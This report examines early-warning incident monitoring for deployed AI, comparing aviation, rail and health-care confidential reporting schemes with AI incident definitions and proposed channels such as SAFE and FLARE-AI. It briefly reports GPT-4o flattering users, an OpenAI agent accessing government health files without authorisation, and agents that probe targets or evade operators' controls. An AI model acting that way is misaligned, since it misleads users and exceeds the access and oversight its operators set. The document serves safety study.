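# Early-Warning Incident Monitoring for Deployed AI in Safety-Critical Settings

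## What early-warning monitoring is and how deployed AI differs

Early-warning incident monitoring looks for emerging faults in a system while the people who run it can still prevent a serious accident. Analysts search for patterns in the errors and close calls that people report, often in confidence, and in the data that equipment records as it runs. Aviation, rail, health care and nuclear power all use it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to do safety-critical work in some of these fields, and lawmakers want comparable warning of its faults. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which interprets a reporting duty in the European Union's AI law, puts an "early warning system" for the authorities first among the duty's aims.

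### The basic terms

A hypothetical hospital runs a model that reads the vital signs and laboratory results of every patient on its general wards and scores each patient's risk of sudden deterioration every hour. A high score triggers a call to an emergency team. The company that developed and sells the model is the provider, and the hospital, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer.

One night the model gives a low score to a man with a spreading infection. Nobody checks on him until morning, and he needs intensive care. This is an *incident*, an event in which a system's operation or failure caused or contributed to harm. On another ward the model makes the same mistake, but a nurse is worried by how her patient looks, takes his blood pressure again and calls a doctor in time. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm, but chance or a safeguard prevented it.

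Suppose both errors happen because the model treats a late blood result as normal. This is a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not any event has yet occurred. It was present from the day the hospital switched the model on, even on nights when the laboratory returned every result on time. A *precursor* is an event or measurable condition that tends to come before a given kind of accident. Here the obvious candidate is a low score that the model computed with results missing. If an analyst finds that missed patients cluster on the wards with the slowest laboratory service, she has a *signal*, a pattern strong enough to justify investigation. It doesn't prove a fault, because those wards may simply have sicker patients.

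The words "contributed to" matter for AI because a model like this one only advises, and the staff could have looked in on the man anyway. The Commission's draft includes a nearly identical case among its examples of indirect causation, in which a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The draft's test is whether the harm would, or probably would, have occurred without the error.

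### Why near misses are worth collecting

Serious accidents are rare, so they provide little data for statistics. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a handbook chapter on reporting systems across several industries, cites an analysis by Bird of 1.5 million reported incidents. For every accident with a serious or disabling injury, Bird counted ten minor injuries, thirty cases of property damage and six hundred events with no visible damage. An organisation that studies only the serious accidents therefore studies one event in 641. Near misses, unlike accidents, also show what prevented harm. From the nurse's report, the hospital can learn that a second blood-pressure reading can catch the model's error, and can then make sure that every ward takes one.

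Monitoring near misses helps prevent accidents only if the two share causes. The chapter offers three pieces of evidence that they do: preliminary data from the Dutch chemical industry, a correlation between traffic conflicts and road accidents, and research on airline crews that traced both incidents and accidents to poor coordination in the cockpit. This evidence is respectable for those three industries, but none of it concerns software.

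Ratios like Bird's are also easy to over-read. Between 1997 and 2000, US railway employees on duty suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries, or about 284 injuries per death. For contractors the counts were 31 and 1,466, or about 47 injuries per death (the chapter prints 77, which does not match its counts). Contractors may do more dangerous work, or they may report fewer of their injuries. The *reporting propensity*, the share of events of a given kind that people report, can change while safety stays the same. The counts also leave out *exposure*, the number of opportunities for harm, so they cannot show which group ran the greater risk per hour worked.

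Wright's study of a confidential reporting system on the Scottish railways is the chapter's sharpest challenge to the idea that minor events predict accidents. Wright drew on 165 reports, interviewed staff who had sent them, and sorted the causes of near misses and of "unsafe acts", in which a worker's own action undermines safety. A typical near miss was a train that stopped too far along because of contaminated rails, while a typical unsafe act was a breach of the driving rules. Technical faults made up 20.7% of the causes of near misses and 1.3% of the causes of unsafe acts. Remote organisational and managerial causes made up 29.7% and 54.3% respectively. Wright took this as a reason to doubt that minor events predict accidents, but the data are not enough to support that conclusion because they compare two kinds of minor event and include no accidents. They do show that an analyst who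 pools all minor events will mix different causes, and that some near misses may have little in common with the accidents they resemble.

There is a further reason to expect this in the hospital. Nurses catch the model's errors when the patient looks ill, so the near-miss file will rarely include the patients most likely to die of a false low score, who look well until they collapse. The hospital should therefore expect the file to be a skewed sample of the model's errors. The file is still worth having, and it is cheap. By one estimate in the chapter, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from US aviation staff, spent about $100 per report.

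### From event to fix

Reporting a problem is only one of several steps between the nurse's observation and a safer model, and the warning can fail at any of them.

1. An event occurs. The model gives a deteriorating patient a low score.
2. Someone or something notices. It may be the nurse, or a program that compares each night's scores with the next day's transfers to intensive care.
3. The recipient records the event and protects the record. The score, the inputs and the model's version number need saving before anything overwrites them. Lawyers writing in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* make the same point about general-purpose models, where traces of the lead-up to a serious incident are often scattered and easily lost. The reporter needs protection too. In a confidential report the recipient knows who sent it and keeps that identity secret, whereas in an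 anonymous report nobody knows.
4. Analysts look for a pattern, in this case missed patients on wards with late blood results.
5. Someone with the authority to act decides whether the signal merits an investigation, and whether the model should stay on in the meantime.
6. The provider corrects the model, or the hospital changes how its staff use it.
7. Users hear of it, at this hospital and at every other one that runs the same model. So does the nurse, because staff who see the organisation act on their concerns have a reason to take part.

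An aviation case from the same chapter shows how a warning can pass through the early steps and still achieve little. A pilot landed with the wheels up because a new noise-cancelling headset had masked the warning horn. Three people tested the headset on the ground and confirmed the fault. The pilot's remedy was to uncover one ear for landing, which left the headset's design unchanged. Meanwhile, a contributor to the British counterpart of the US reporting system complained that half-worn headsets were themselves a significant risk to flight safety.

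### What is different about deployed AI

A fault in a model is present wherever the model runs. Aircraft of the same type can also share a design fault, so the difference from conventional equipment is partly one of degree. But many machinery failures come from wear or poor maintenance and affect one machine at a time, whereas copies of a model do not wear out separately. Suppose 300 hospitals use the deterioration model and each sees two unexplained misses a year. No single hospital would have grounds for suspicion, but anyone who could pool the reports would have 600 cases a year, and one correction could reach all the hospitals at once. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether harm from one model across many separate deployments is one incident or many.

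The model may also change while it is in use, without its users knowing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two such changes in consumer chatbots. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter its users. OpenAI's tentative explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation) led the chatbot to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. These cases show why a report needs a version number. If the provider updates the model between two near misses, the two reports describe different systems. However, a hospital model may well be under stricter control than a chatbot, and the two cases don't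 show how often clinical software changes unannounced. Accuracy can also fall without an update when the patients or the hospital's practices change, which is one form of *drift*.

Some AI failures are also hard to notice. The Commission's draft lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. Downtime is obvious to everyone on the ward, but a misclassification is easy to miss because a false low score looks exactly like a correct one. The nurse in the example caught the error only because she had evidence of her own, and staff who have learned to trust the score will look for such evidence less often.

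Automated checks help, but they miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Cloud services differ greatly from hospital wards, so this percentage should not be applied to hospitals. Sidhu and colleagues also report a more general finding that probably does apply there, which is that providers and deployers may both be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, and that these come to light only when the people affected speak up.

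Finally, no single party has all the evidence about an incident. The provider knows what changed in the last update but may never learn what happened to a patient. The hospital has the patient's outcome but may have no access to the model's inner workings. Whether the nurse relied on the score or ignored it may not be recorded by either organisation. With other AI products, the evidence is also spread across cloud companies and the developers of applications that use the model's output. According to Ezell and colleagues, existing incident databases rely largely on public information and usually lack sensitive material such as an AI agent's reasoning trace, which investigators may need to find a cause. Knowledge of a railway is also divided between manufacturer, operator and driver, but established high-risk industries have a routine for combining such knowledge. AI lacks one, and Sidhu and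 colleagues found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance for it.

### Which definitions leave out near misses

Whether a scheme receives the nurse's report depends first on what the scheme counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats this as a design choice and lists how far a risk has materialised as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The three most widely used definitions all differ on this point.

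The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves the word "incident" for actual harm. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes harm to health, the operation of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that expressly includes near misses. The nurse's case is therefore a hazard, but so is the late-results fault itself. A hospital would do better to keep the two apart, so that it can count events like the nurse's case and remove the fault behind them.

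The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes near misses. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count an event as an AI incident if an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. A potential harm with no qualifying event is an "AI issue". An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power therefore qualifies, while one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. This rule keeps routine successes out of the archive, but it also excludes evidence that a safeguard is being relied on heavily. The rule is also hard to apply in hospitals, because the guide allows that an AI system can include human operators and workflows. A nurse who acts on a hunch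 is plainly outside the system, but one who carries out a check required by the model's operating procedure may not be.

The EU's AI Act has the narrowest definition of the three. It defines only a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of a list of grave harms, including death or serious harm to a person's health. This excludes near misses. The three definitions classify the same fault at the hospital as follows.

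| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses a patient, who needs intensive care | AI incident | AI incident | Serious incident |
| A nurse catches the error on her own initiative | AI hazard | AI incident (near harm) | Outside the definition |
| A backup alarm within the system catches the error | AI hazard | Usually not near harm | Outside the definition |
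| The fault exists, but no event has yet occurred | AI hazard | AI issue | Outside the definition |

Limiting reports to serious incidents can keep authorities from receiving a flow of reports that call for no action, as the European Commission argues in discussing infringements of fundamental rights. But it can also exclude early warnings. The Commission lists a large drop in the model's accuracy as a malfunction, yet the drop is not a serious incident as long as the nurses make up for it.

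A broad definition does not by itself bring in reports either. The AI Incident Database records publicly documented allegations. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes how the OECD's own monitor identified its cases from news media, with open submissions still to come. Monitoring based on news coverage misses incidents that don't make the news, such as a nurse saving a patient during a night shift.

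## Confidential reporting in aviation, rail and health care

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which many later schemes copied, grew out of a near miss that only one airline heard about. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told United, which told its other pilots but had no mechanism for warning other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place. They descended to 1,800 feet before the part of the approach where that altitude was safe, and the aircraft hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

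### Why NASA runs the system

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, first tried to collect such reports itself. It launched a voluntary programme in spring 1975, and an early FAA report form offered relief from disciplinary action for incidents reported within five days. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their certificates, so it was asking people to report their own mistakes to the body that could punish them. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the US aircraft owners' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the programme.

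The FAA and NASA therefore agreed in August 1975 that NASA, which does aviation research but cannot discipline pilots, would receive and analyse the reports. The system began operating on 15 April 1976. The FAA still pays for it and grants the legal protection, while NASA holds the reports. Under the current policy, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask for the reports and NASA will not release them. The analysts are active and retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics, and NASA bars them from ongoing employment with the FAA or an airline.

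### The path of one report

In 2023 the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) sent Los Angeles airport a notice about confusing taxiway markings. Suppose a pilot there nearly turns onto closed pavement in heavy rain because she cannot see the painted X. She can file a report with ASRS online or by post, or her airline can forward one from its own reporting programme. Her name and contact details go on an identification strip at the top of the ASRS form.

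Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They refer reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). These referrals include the reporter's name. If the analysts find an urgent hazard in any other report, NASA removes the identifying details and passes on the warning.

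Analysts assign every report a broad category but fully analyse only some. In a full analysis, they combine accounts of the same event and code them in a standard vocabulary. An analyst may telephone the pilot at this stage to clarify her report. NASA then stamps the identification strip and returns it to her as a receipt, deletes her details and destroys the original report. The coded version, without identifying details, goes into a public database. The FAA's older *Advisory Circular 00-46D* said that *de-identification*, the removal of details that could reveal the people or organisations involved, normally took place within 72 hours. The current policy only requires NASA to de-identify reports in a timely manner.

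The report is thus confidential at first and becomes anonymous once NASA no longer holds the pilot's name. After that, a leak cannot expose the name, but nobody can ask the pilot another question if a pattern emerges a year later. The FAA stated in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

For a hazard like this one, NASA issues an Alert Bulletin if time is critical and a For Your Information notice if it is not. The Los Angeles airport received a For Your Information notice. It replied that the area met standards, but accepted that the markings could be hard to identify in bad weather. It promised to enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway edge. An inspection that checked only for compliance would not have flagged the markings. Another notice that year led the FAA to find that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding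 pattern. NASA cannot order corrections, so both depended on the recipient's cooperation.

### How many reports, and from whom

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has taken in over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The annual count fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic cut flying, and recovered to 106,087 in 2023. In *Part 135 and Business Operator Low Altitude Events*, Koteskey and Hooey (2024) counted 112,816 reports in the first ten months of 2024 and forecast more than 130,000 for the year. Intake still varies by month. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and NASA issued 36 alerts.

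Few reports lead to an alert. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) reported that NASA expected to issue about 243 alerts that year, or roughly one for every 440 reports. The other reports are still useful because researchers and investigators search the database, and NASA prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, so that other crews can learn from them.

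Of 131,224 reports in the year to September 2024, Koteskey and Hooey attributed 52.1% to airline flight crews, 15.7% to flight attendants, 14.4% to private and other general-aviation crews, 3.3% to maintenance staff and 3.2% to air traffic controllers. These shares are not adjusted for exposure, and some groups can also report elsewhere.

### What the reporter gets

The pilot has two separate protections. One covers the report itself: a federal regulation, which NASA (2021) reproduces, bars the FAA from using it, or information derived from it, in enforcement, except where it concerns an accident or a crime. The other covers the violation. The FAA may learn from a controller, say, that she entered closed pavement, and it remains free to act on that. It may then find that she broke a rule, but it will neither impose a civil penalty nor suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

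1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No FAA enforcement action has found her in violation during the five years before the event.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

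The stamped strip is the pilot's proof that she met the last condition. Under the third condition, a pilot who benefits from the waiver once may not qualify again for five years, because the waiver removes the penalty but leaves the finding of a violation. She can still report as often as she likes, but she has less to gain.

The word "inadvertent" has caused the most trouble. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), which Rotor & Wing International describes as the long-standing "gold standard" on the question, a federal appeals court essentially asked whether the act resulted from a purposeful choice. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which a pilot lost the waiver after the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, upheld a finding that the conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Shackelford's *Intentional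 Operation of Aircraft Into IMC Negates Sanction Waiver* describes a pilot who filed on time but lost the waiver for flying into instrument conditions (cloud or poor visibility) on purpose.

These cases show how hard it is to apply a *just culture*, a rule under which honest mistakes go unpunished but gross negligence and intentional violations do not. A professional who weighs a situation in good faith and chooses wrongly has made an honest mistake in the ordinary sense, but may fall outside the waiver because she made a choice. The people best able to explain a bad decision are therefore less sure of protection than those whose attention slipped.

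### Other ways to divide the work

ASRS keeps the employer out of the process. Other schemes involve the employer, which makes local problems easier to fix but requires the reporter to trust more people.

| Scheme | Who receives the report | Main protection | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Action Program (US airlines) | A committee of company, staff and FAA | No FAA penalty for accepted reports | Corrective action, and status on request |
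| CIRAS (British rail) | An independent confidential service | The employer does not learn the name | The company's reply, passed on by CIRAS |
| C3RS (US rail) | NASA, then a joint review team | No discipline or federal penalty for qualifying reports | Corrective action from the review team |
| Patient Safety Organizations (US health care) | An outside organisation that works with the hospital | Legal privilege for the safety analysis, and a ban on retaliation | Analysis for the hospital, which may or may not reach the staff |
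| Regulation 376/2014 (EU aviation) | Usually the employer, with a route to the authority | Limits on punishment by the state and the employer | A duty on employers to inform staff about follow-up |

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) operates inside individual airlines and other aviation companies. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector review each report together. They decide by consensus, meaning every member can accept the result even if it is nobody's first choice. If they cannot agree on an apparent violation, the FAA member decides whether to accept the report. The regulator therefore takes part in the review, which the designers of ASRS had tried to avoid. In return, the committee can interview people, investigate and order retraining. An employee who fails to complete the retraining loses the program's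 protection.

ASAP's exclusions resemble those of ASRS. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* lists criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol, intentional falsification, reckless conduct and intentional violations. Pilots implicated by a colleague's report also have a reason to file their own. The committee may invite them to do so, and if they don't, the possible violation goes to the FAA. The committee has less power over the company than over employees, since management may decline its recommendations about systemic problems. If management does, the programme's manager must record the reason.

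CIRAS began in the 1990s as the Scottish rail scheme that Wright studied, and now covers railways across Britain and some other transport. Its staff know who the reporter is and can ask questions. They send the company an account with the identity removed and pass the company's reply back to the reporter. CIRAS offers no legal immunity, so reporters are protected only while their identity stays secret, and in a small depot the details of an event may identify the only person who could have seen it. The American scheme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), combines the two aviation models. NASA runs it with the Federal Railroad Administration and removes identities from the reports. A team from management, the unions and the regulator then looks for causes and remedies. Railways join voluntarily, so workers are protected only if their employer has joined.

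Patient Safety Organizations also address the fear that safety reports will be used in lawsuits. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets US hospitals send safety information to these outside organisations without giving it to plaintiffs' lawyers. If the nurse in the earlier example reports the model's false low score through such an arrangement, courts generally cannot obtain the resulting analysis, and the law bars her hospital from retaliating against her for reporting in good faith. Courts can still obtain the patient's medical record. The law protects the hospital's inquiry more than it protects the nurse, because it gives her no general immunity for her own mistakes.

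Regulation 376/2014 requires people to report certain aviation events across the EU and requires voluntary channels for the rest. It also writes just culture into law. Member states must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that they learn of only through these reports, although criminal law takes precedence. Employers must not penalise staff on the basis of a report, except for wilful misconduct or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk. Because the employer normally receives the report, only the few people who need the names are supposed to see them. Staff can complain to a national body if the employer breaks these rules.

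### How much goes unreported

Health care has the best measurements of under-reporting, because researchers can check incident reports against patients' records. Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, reviewed the records of 1,006 admissions to one large English hospital and searched its reporting system for the same patients. They found 324 incidents, of which the reporting system contained 54 (17%). The system had captured six of the 110 admissions in which an incident harmed the patient. The patients' records were also incomplete, since 21 incidents appeared only in the reporting system.

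An American study found a similar gap and examined the reasons more closely. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, the inspector general of the US health department (2012) took harmful events among Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 and asked the hospitals which ones their staff had reported. Staff had reported an estimated 14%. According to hospital administrators, staff had not seen another 61% as events to report. The remaining 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Better protection for staff who report might recover some of that 25%, but it would do little for the 61%, because those staff needed to know which events to report.

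ASRS as a whole has no comparable figure, because nobody has a complete list of the events its reporters could have described. The FAA tells users of the database that reports represent only part of the total, and that people in some segments of aviation are considerably more motivated to file than those in others. It advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends. Pooled flight data could help check the reporting of events that aircraft record, such as an excessive descent rate, but not of a misunderstanding between two people.

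### Does protection bring in more reports?

In 2001 Denmark replaced a punitive regime for air traffic controllers and pilots with a confidential one that protected people who reported promptly. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, describes a rise in controllers' reports from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The danger can't have risen sixtyfold in a year, so most of the increase must have come from controllers reporting a larger share of incidents. It is harder to say how much of the increase was due to the protection, because the new law also made reporting compulsory, management campaigned for it, and the comparison has no control group.

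The growth of ASRS is weaker evidence because its legal protection has stayed broadly similar for decades while the number of reports it receives has multiplied. Over that time, online filing and transfers from airline programmes have also made reporting easier.

People also tend to interpret report counts favourably, whether they rise or fall. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that officials called the 2023 surge in ASRS intake a sign of a healthy safety culture. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that ASAP reports from the charter-aviation safety foundation's 292 participating members fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested seasonal effects and improved safety as explanations, though it conceded that people might simply be reporting less.

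### Does reporting prevent accidents?

There is little direct evidence that confidential reporting prevents accidents. NASA credits its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with helping to bring about several lasting changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, but it acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented. US airline flying became much safer over the same decades, but engines, simulators, collision-warning equipment and many other things also improved, so the trend shows only a correlation.

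The evidence from rail is closer to a test. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012) describes fewer derailments at one pilot site partway through the trial. This is encouraging because the number of derailments does not depend on anyone's willingness to file a confidential report. But one site is very little evidence, and a workplace that volunteers for such a trial may be improving for other reasons.

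*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson, Young et al., 2009) compared reporting rates in English hospitals with other safety measures. Staff tended to rate the reporting culture more highly in hospitals that reported more incidents. Reporting rates had no apparent association with standardised mortality ratios, which compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its patients. Reporting could still have a real benefit that these ratios don't show, because most hospital deaths have nothing to do with safety incidents. But the result undermines any claim that a high reporting rate by itself shows that a hospital is safer.

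Individual corrections are the better argument for reporting. Someone noticed that two charts disagreed, and the FAA committed to correcting them. The link between the observation and the FAA's response is clear without statistics, but the example doesn't show how many such corrections it takes to prevent one crash.

### Selective reports, familiar hazards and silence

Critics rightly say that reports are selective. The people who file them choose what to include, and the FAA warns that some may play down their own fault. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. NASA does not verify the accounts, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Defenders usually reply that a warning system does not need a representative sample, because a single credible account of a misleading chart justifies checking the chart.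 This argument holds for hazards that someone can inspect, but fails when a manager uses the reports to rank airports or declare a problem solved.

A second complaint is that reports keep describing well-known hazards. Koteskey and Hooey retrieved 732 records of business, charter and private aircraft flying too low near terrain between January 2021 and July 2024. Human factors contributed to 653 of them, most often a loss of situational awareness, which is a familiar problem to safety managers. The narratives are more useful than the categories. One corporate crew had studied a departure from Van Nuys, California, and checked it against the flight computer, but the aircraft still turned past the charted heading of 110 degrees to about 090 before a controller intervened with a low-altitude alert. This account gives an investigator a specific procedure and piece of automation to examine.

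Repetition can also mean that nobody has acted on the earlier reports. Macrae (2016) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that health care copied aviation's emphasis on collecting reports without its capacity to investigate them, and so collects too many reports and does too little with them. On this view, hospitals should aim for fewer reports of familiar events and more work on surprising ones. This carries a risk, because familiar hazards still kill people. After the January 2025 midair collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, the NTSB found that the design of the airspace itself posed an intolerable risk.

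*Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia. The barrier they named most often was lack of feedback, cited by 57.7% of the doctors and 61.8% of the nurses, and near misses were among the events they were least likely to report. In a later survey by the US inspector general, *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), nearly all participating hospitals called working with these organizations valuable. That survey was answered by hospitals rather than individual staff, however, and a hospital can receive an excellent analysis without the nurse who prompted it hearing back. CIRAS addresses this more directly by getting an answer from the company and sending it to the person who raised the concern.

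## Confidential reporting channels for AI faults

The nurse who caught the deterioration model's false low score can tell her hospital, and the hospital can tell the provider. Neither step warns the other hospitals that run the same model. In aviation, NASA would warn other operators without revealing who had reported the problem. AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), although several groups have built or proposed parts of one.

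### Seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, lists seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made. Wei and Heim used these to compare systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care.

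A reporting system's goal limits most of its other design choices. Few systems both help people learn from failures and hold someone accountable for them, because the threat of a fine deters voluntary reports. In the nine industries, regulators usually run the compulsory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run the ones meant for learning. Compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm, which leaves near misses and hazards to voluntary channels.

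Collecting reports from several groups gives a more complete record of incidents. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. The same should hold for AI, where the evidence is also spread across several groups.

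People also tend to report to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. The nurse will probably tell her hospital too, so a national channel needs a way for hospitals to forward reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the responsible agency.

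The type of incident affects how openly the recipient can share a report. Safety incidents, in which an AI system harms people, call for wide warnings. A warning about a security incident, in which outsiders attack a system, can also help the next attacker. Most of the reporting systems that Wei and Heim reviewed do not accept reports of both safety incidents and rights violations, though one AI fault can cause both.

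Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined C3RS, the US railway scheme modelled on ASRS, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed channel for companies to report AI security failures in confidence. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations that the chip maker Nvidia launched in July 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft proposal, which the alliance published on 4 August.

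The draft mainly concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any case where an AI system enters someone else's system without authorisation or exposes confidential information. They would also report certain near misses, and cases where an agent keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. A company could not use the excuse that it believed the agent was in a simulation.

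Members would have several deadlines to meet. Cybersecurity Dive gives the one for customers, and Axios most of the others:

- They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible.
- They would tell customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure.
- They would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
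- They would report on their remedies within 90 days.

SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls against them.

The draft was still open for comment in early September, according to Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. The alliance had just come under the governance of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members. Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy conceded that some companies would ask whether sharing was in their interest.

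SAFE would do little for the nurse, because a model that treats a late blood result as normal has not broken into a system or leaked data. The draft invites AI deployers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, so its scope could grow, but she would still depend on her hospital or the provider to join.

### FLARE-AI and the public databases

A fault in a general-purpose model can appear in many companies' products, and whoever finds it may have to fill in a separate form for each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The survey found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same fault.

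Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free reporting form, in response. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reporters who answer yes to the last question see guidance on contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Everyone else completes six required fields and can fill in up to 30. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients, such as the developer, security agencies and incident databases, based on the model named in the report. The reporter can choose among them or download the file without sending it.

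Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a demonstration version of FLARE-AI on 1 July, as described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). At that stage it delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it brings in more reports or leads to faster repairs. Unlike NASA's reporting system, FLARE-AI has no analysts and by default keeps no copies of reports, so a pattern across hospitals would go unnoticed unless a recipient pooled their reports.

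The AI Incident Database and similar public archives do keep what they receive. The database accepts anonymous submissions through a form with seven required fields, but it relies on public documents, so it would probably miss the nurse's case. Wei and Heim found that such archives often lack both the details needed for learning and the backing of industry and government. News coverage also distorts their counts. With better backing, a US directory of dam incidents can draw on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional bodies and private collections.

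### What developers and hospitals report now

Developers of the most advanced models mostly decide for themselves when to tell outsiders about a failure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health-statistics service. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing old records, and notified the government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. Even if OpenAI found the breach on the last day of August, it took longer than the four business days that SAFE's draft allows for a first report. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the delay between the breach and its discovery.

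OpenAI's Chris Lehane admitted that the company should have been much faster. He supported notification rules but did not commit to a deadline. He said that some governments want a thorough analysis, while others want to be told immediately. A short first report with later additions would satisfy both. SAFE's draft takes this approach, and Wei and Heim suggest a similar one for severe incidents.

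Official US guidance has focused mainly on AI systems before deployment. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for agents that evade their operators' controls during training and evaluation. The practices do not cover models already in use in hospitals.

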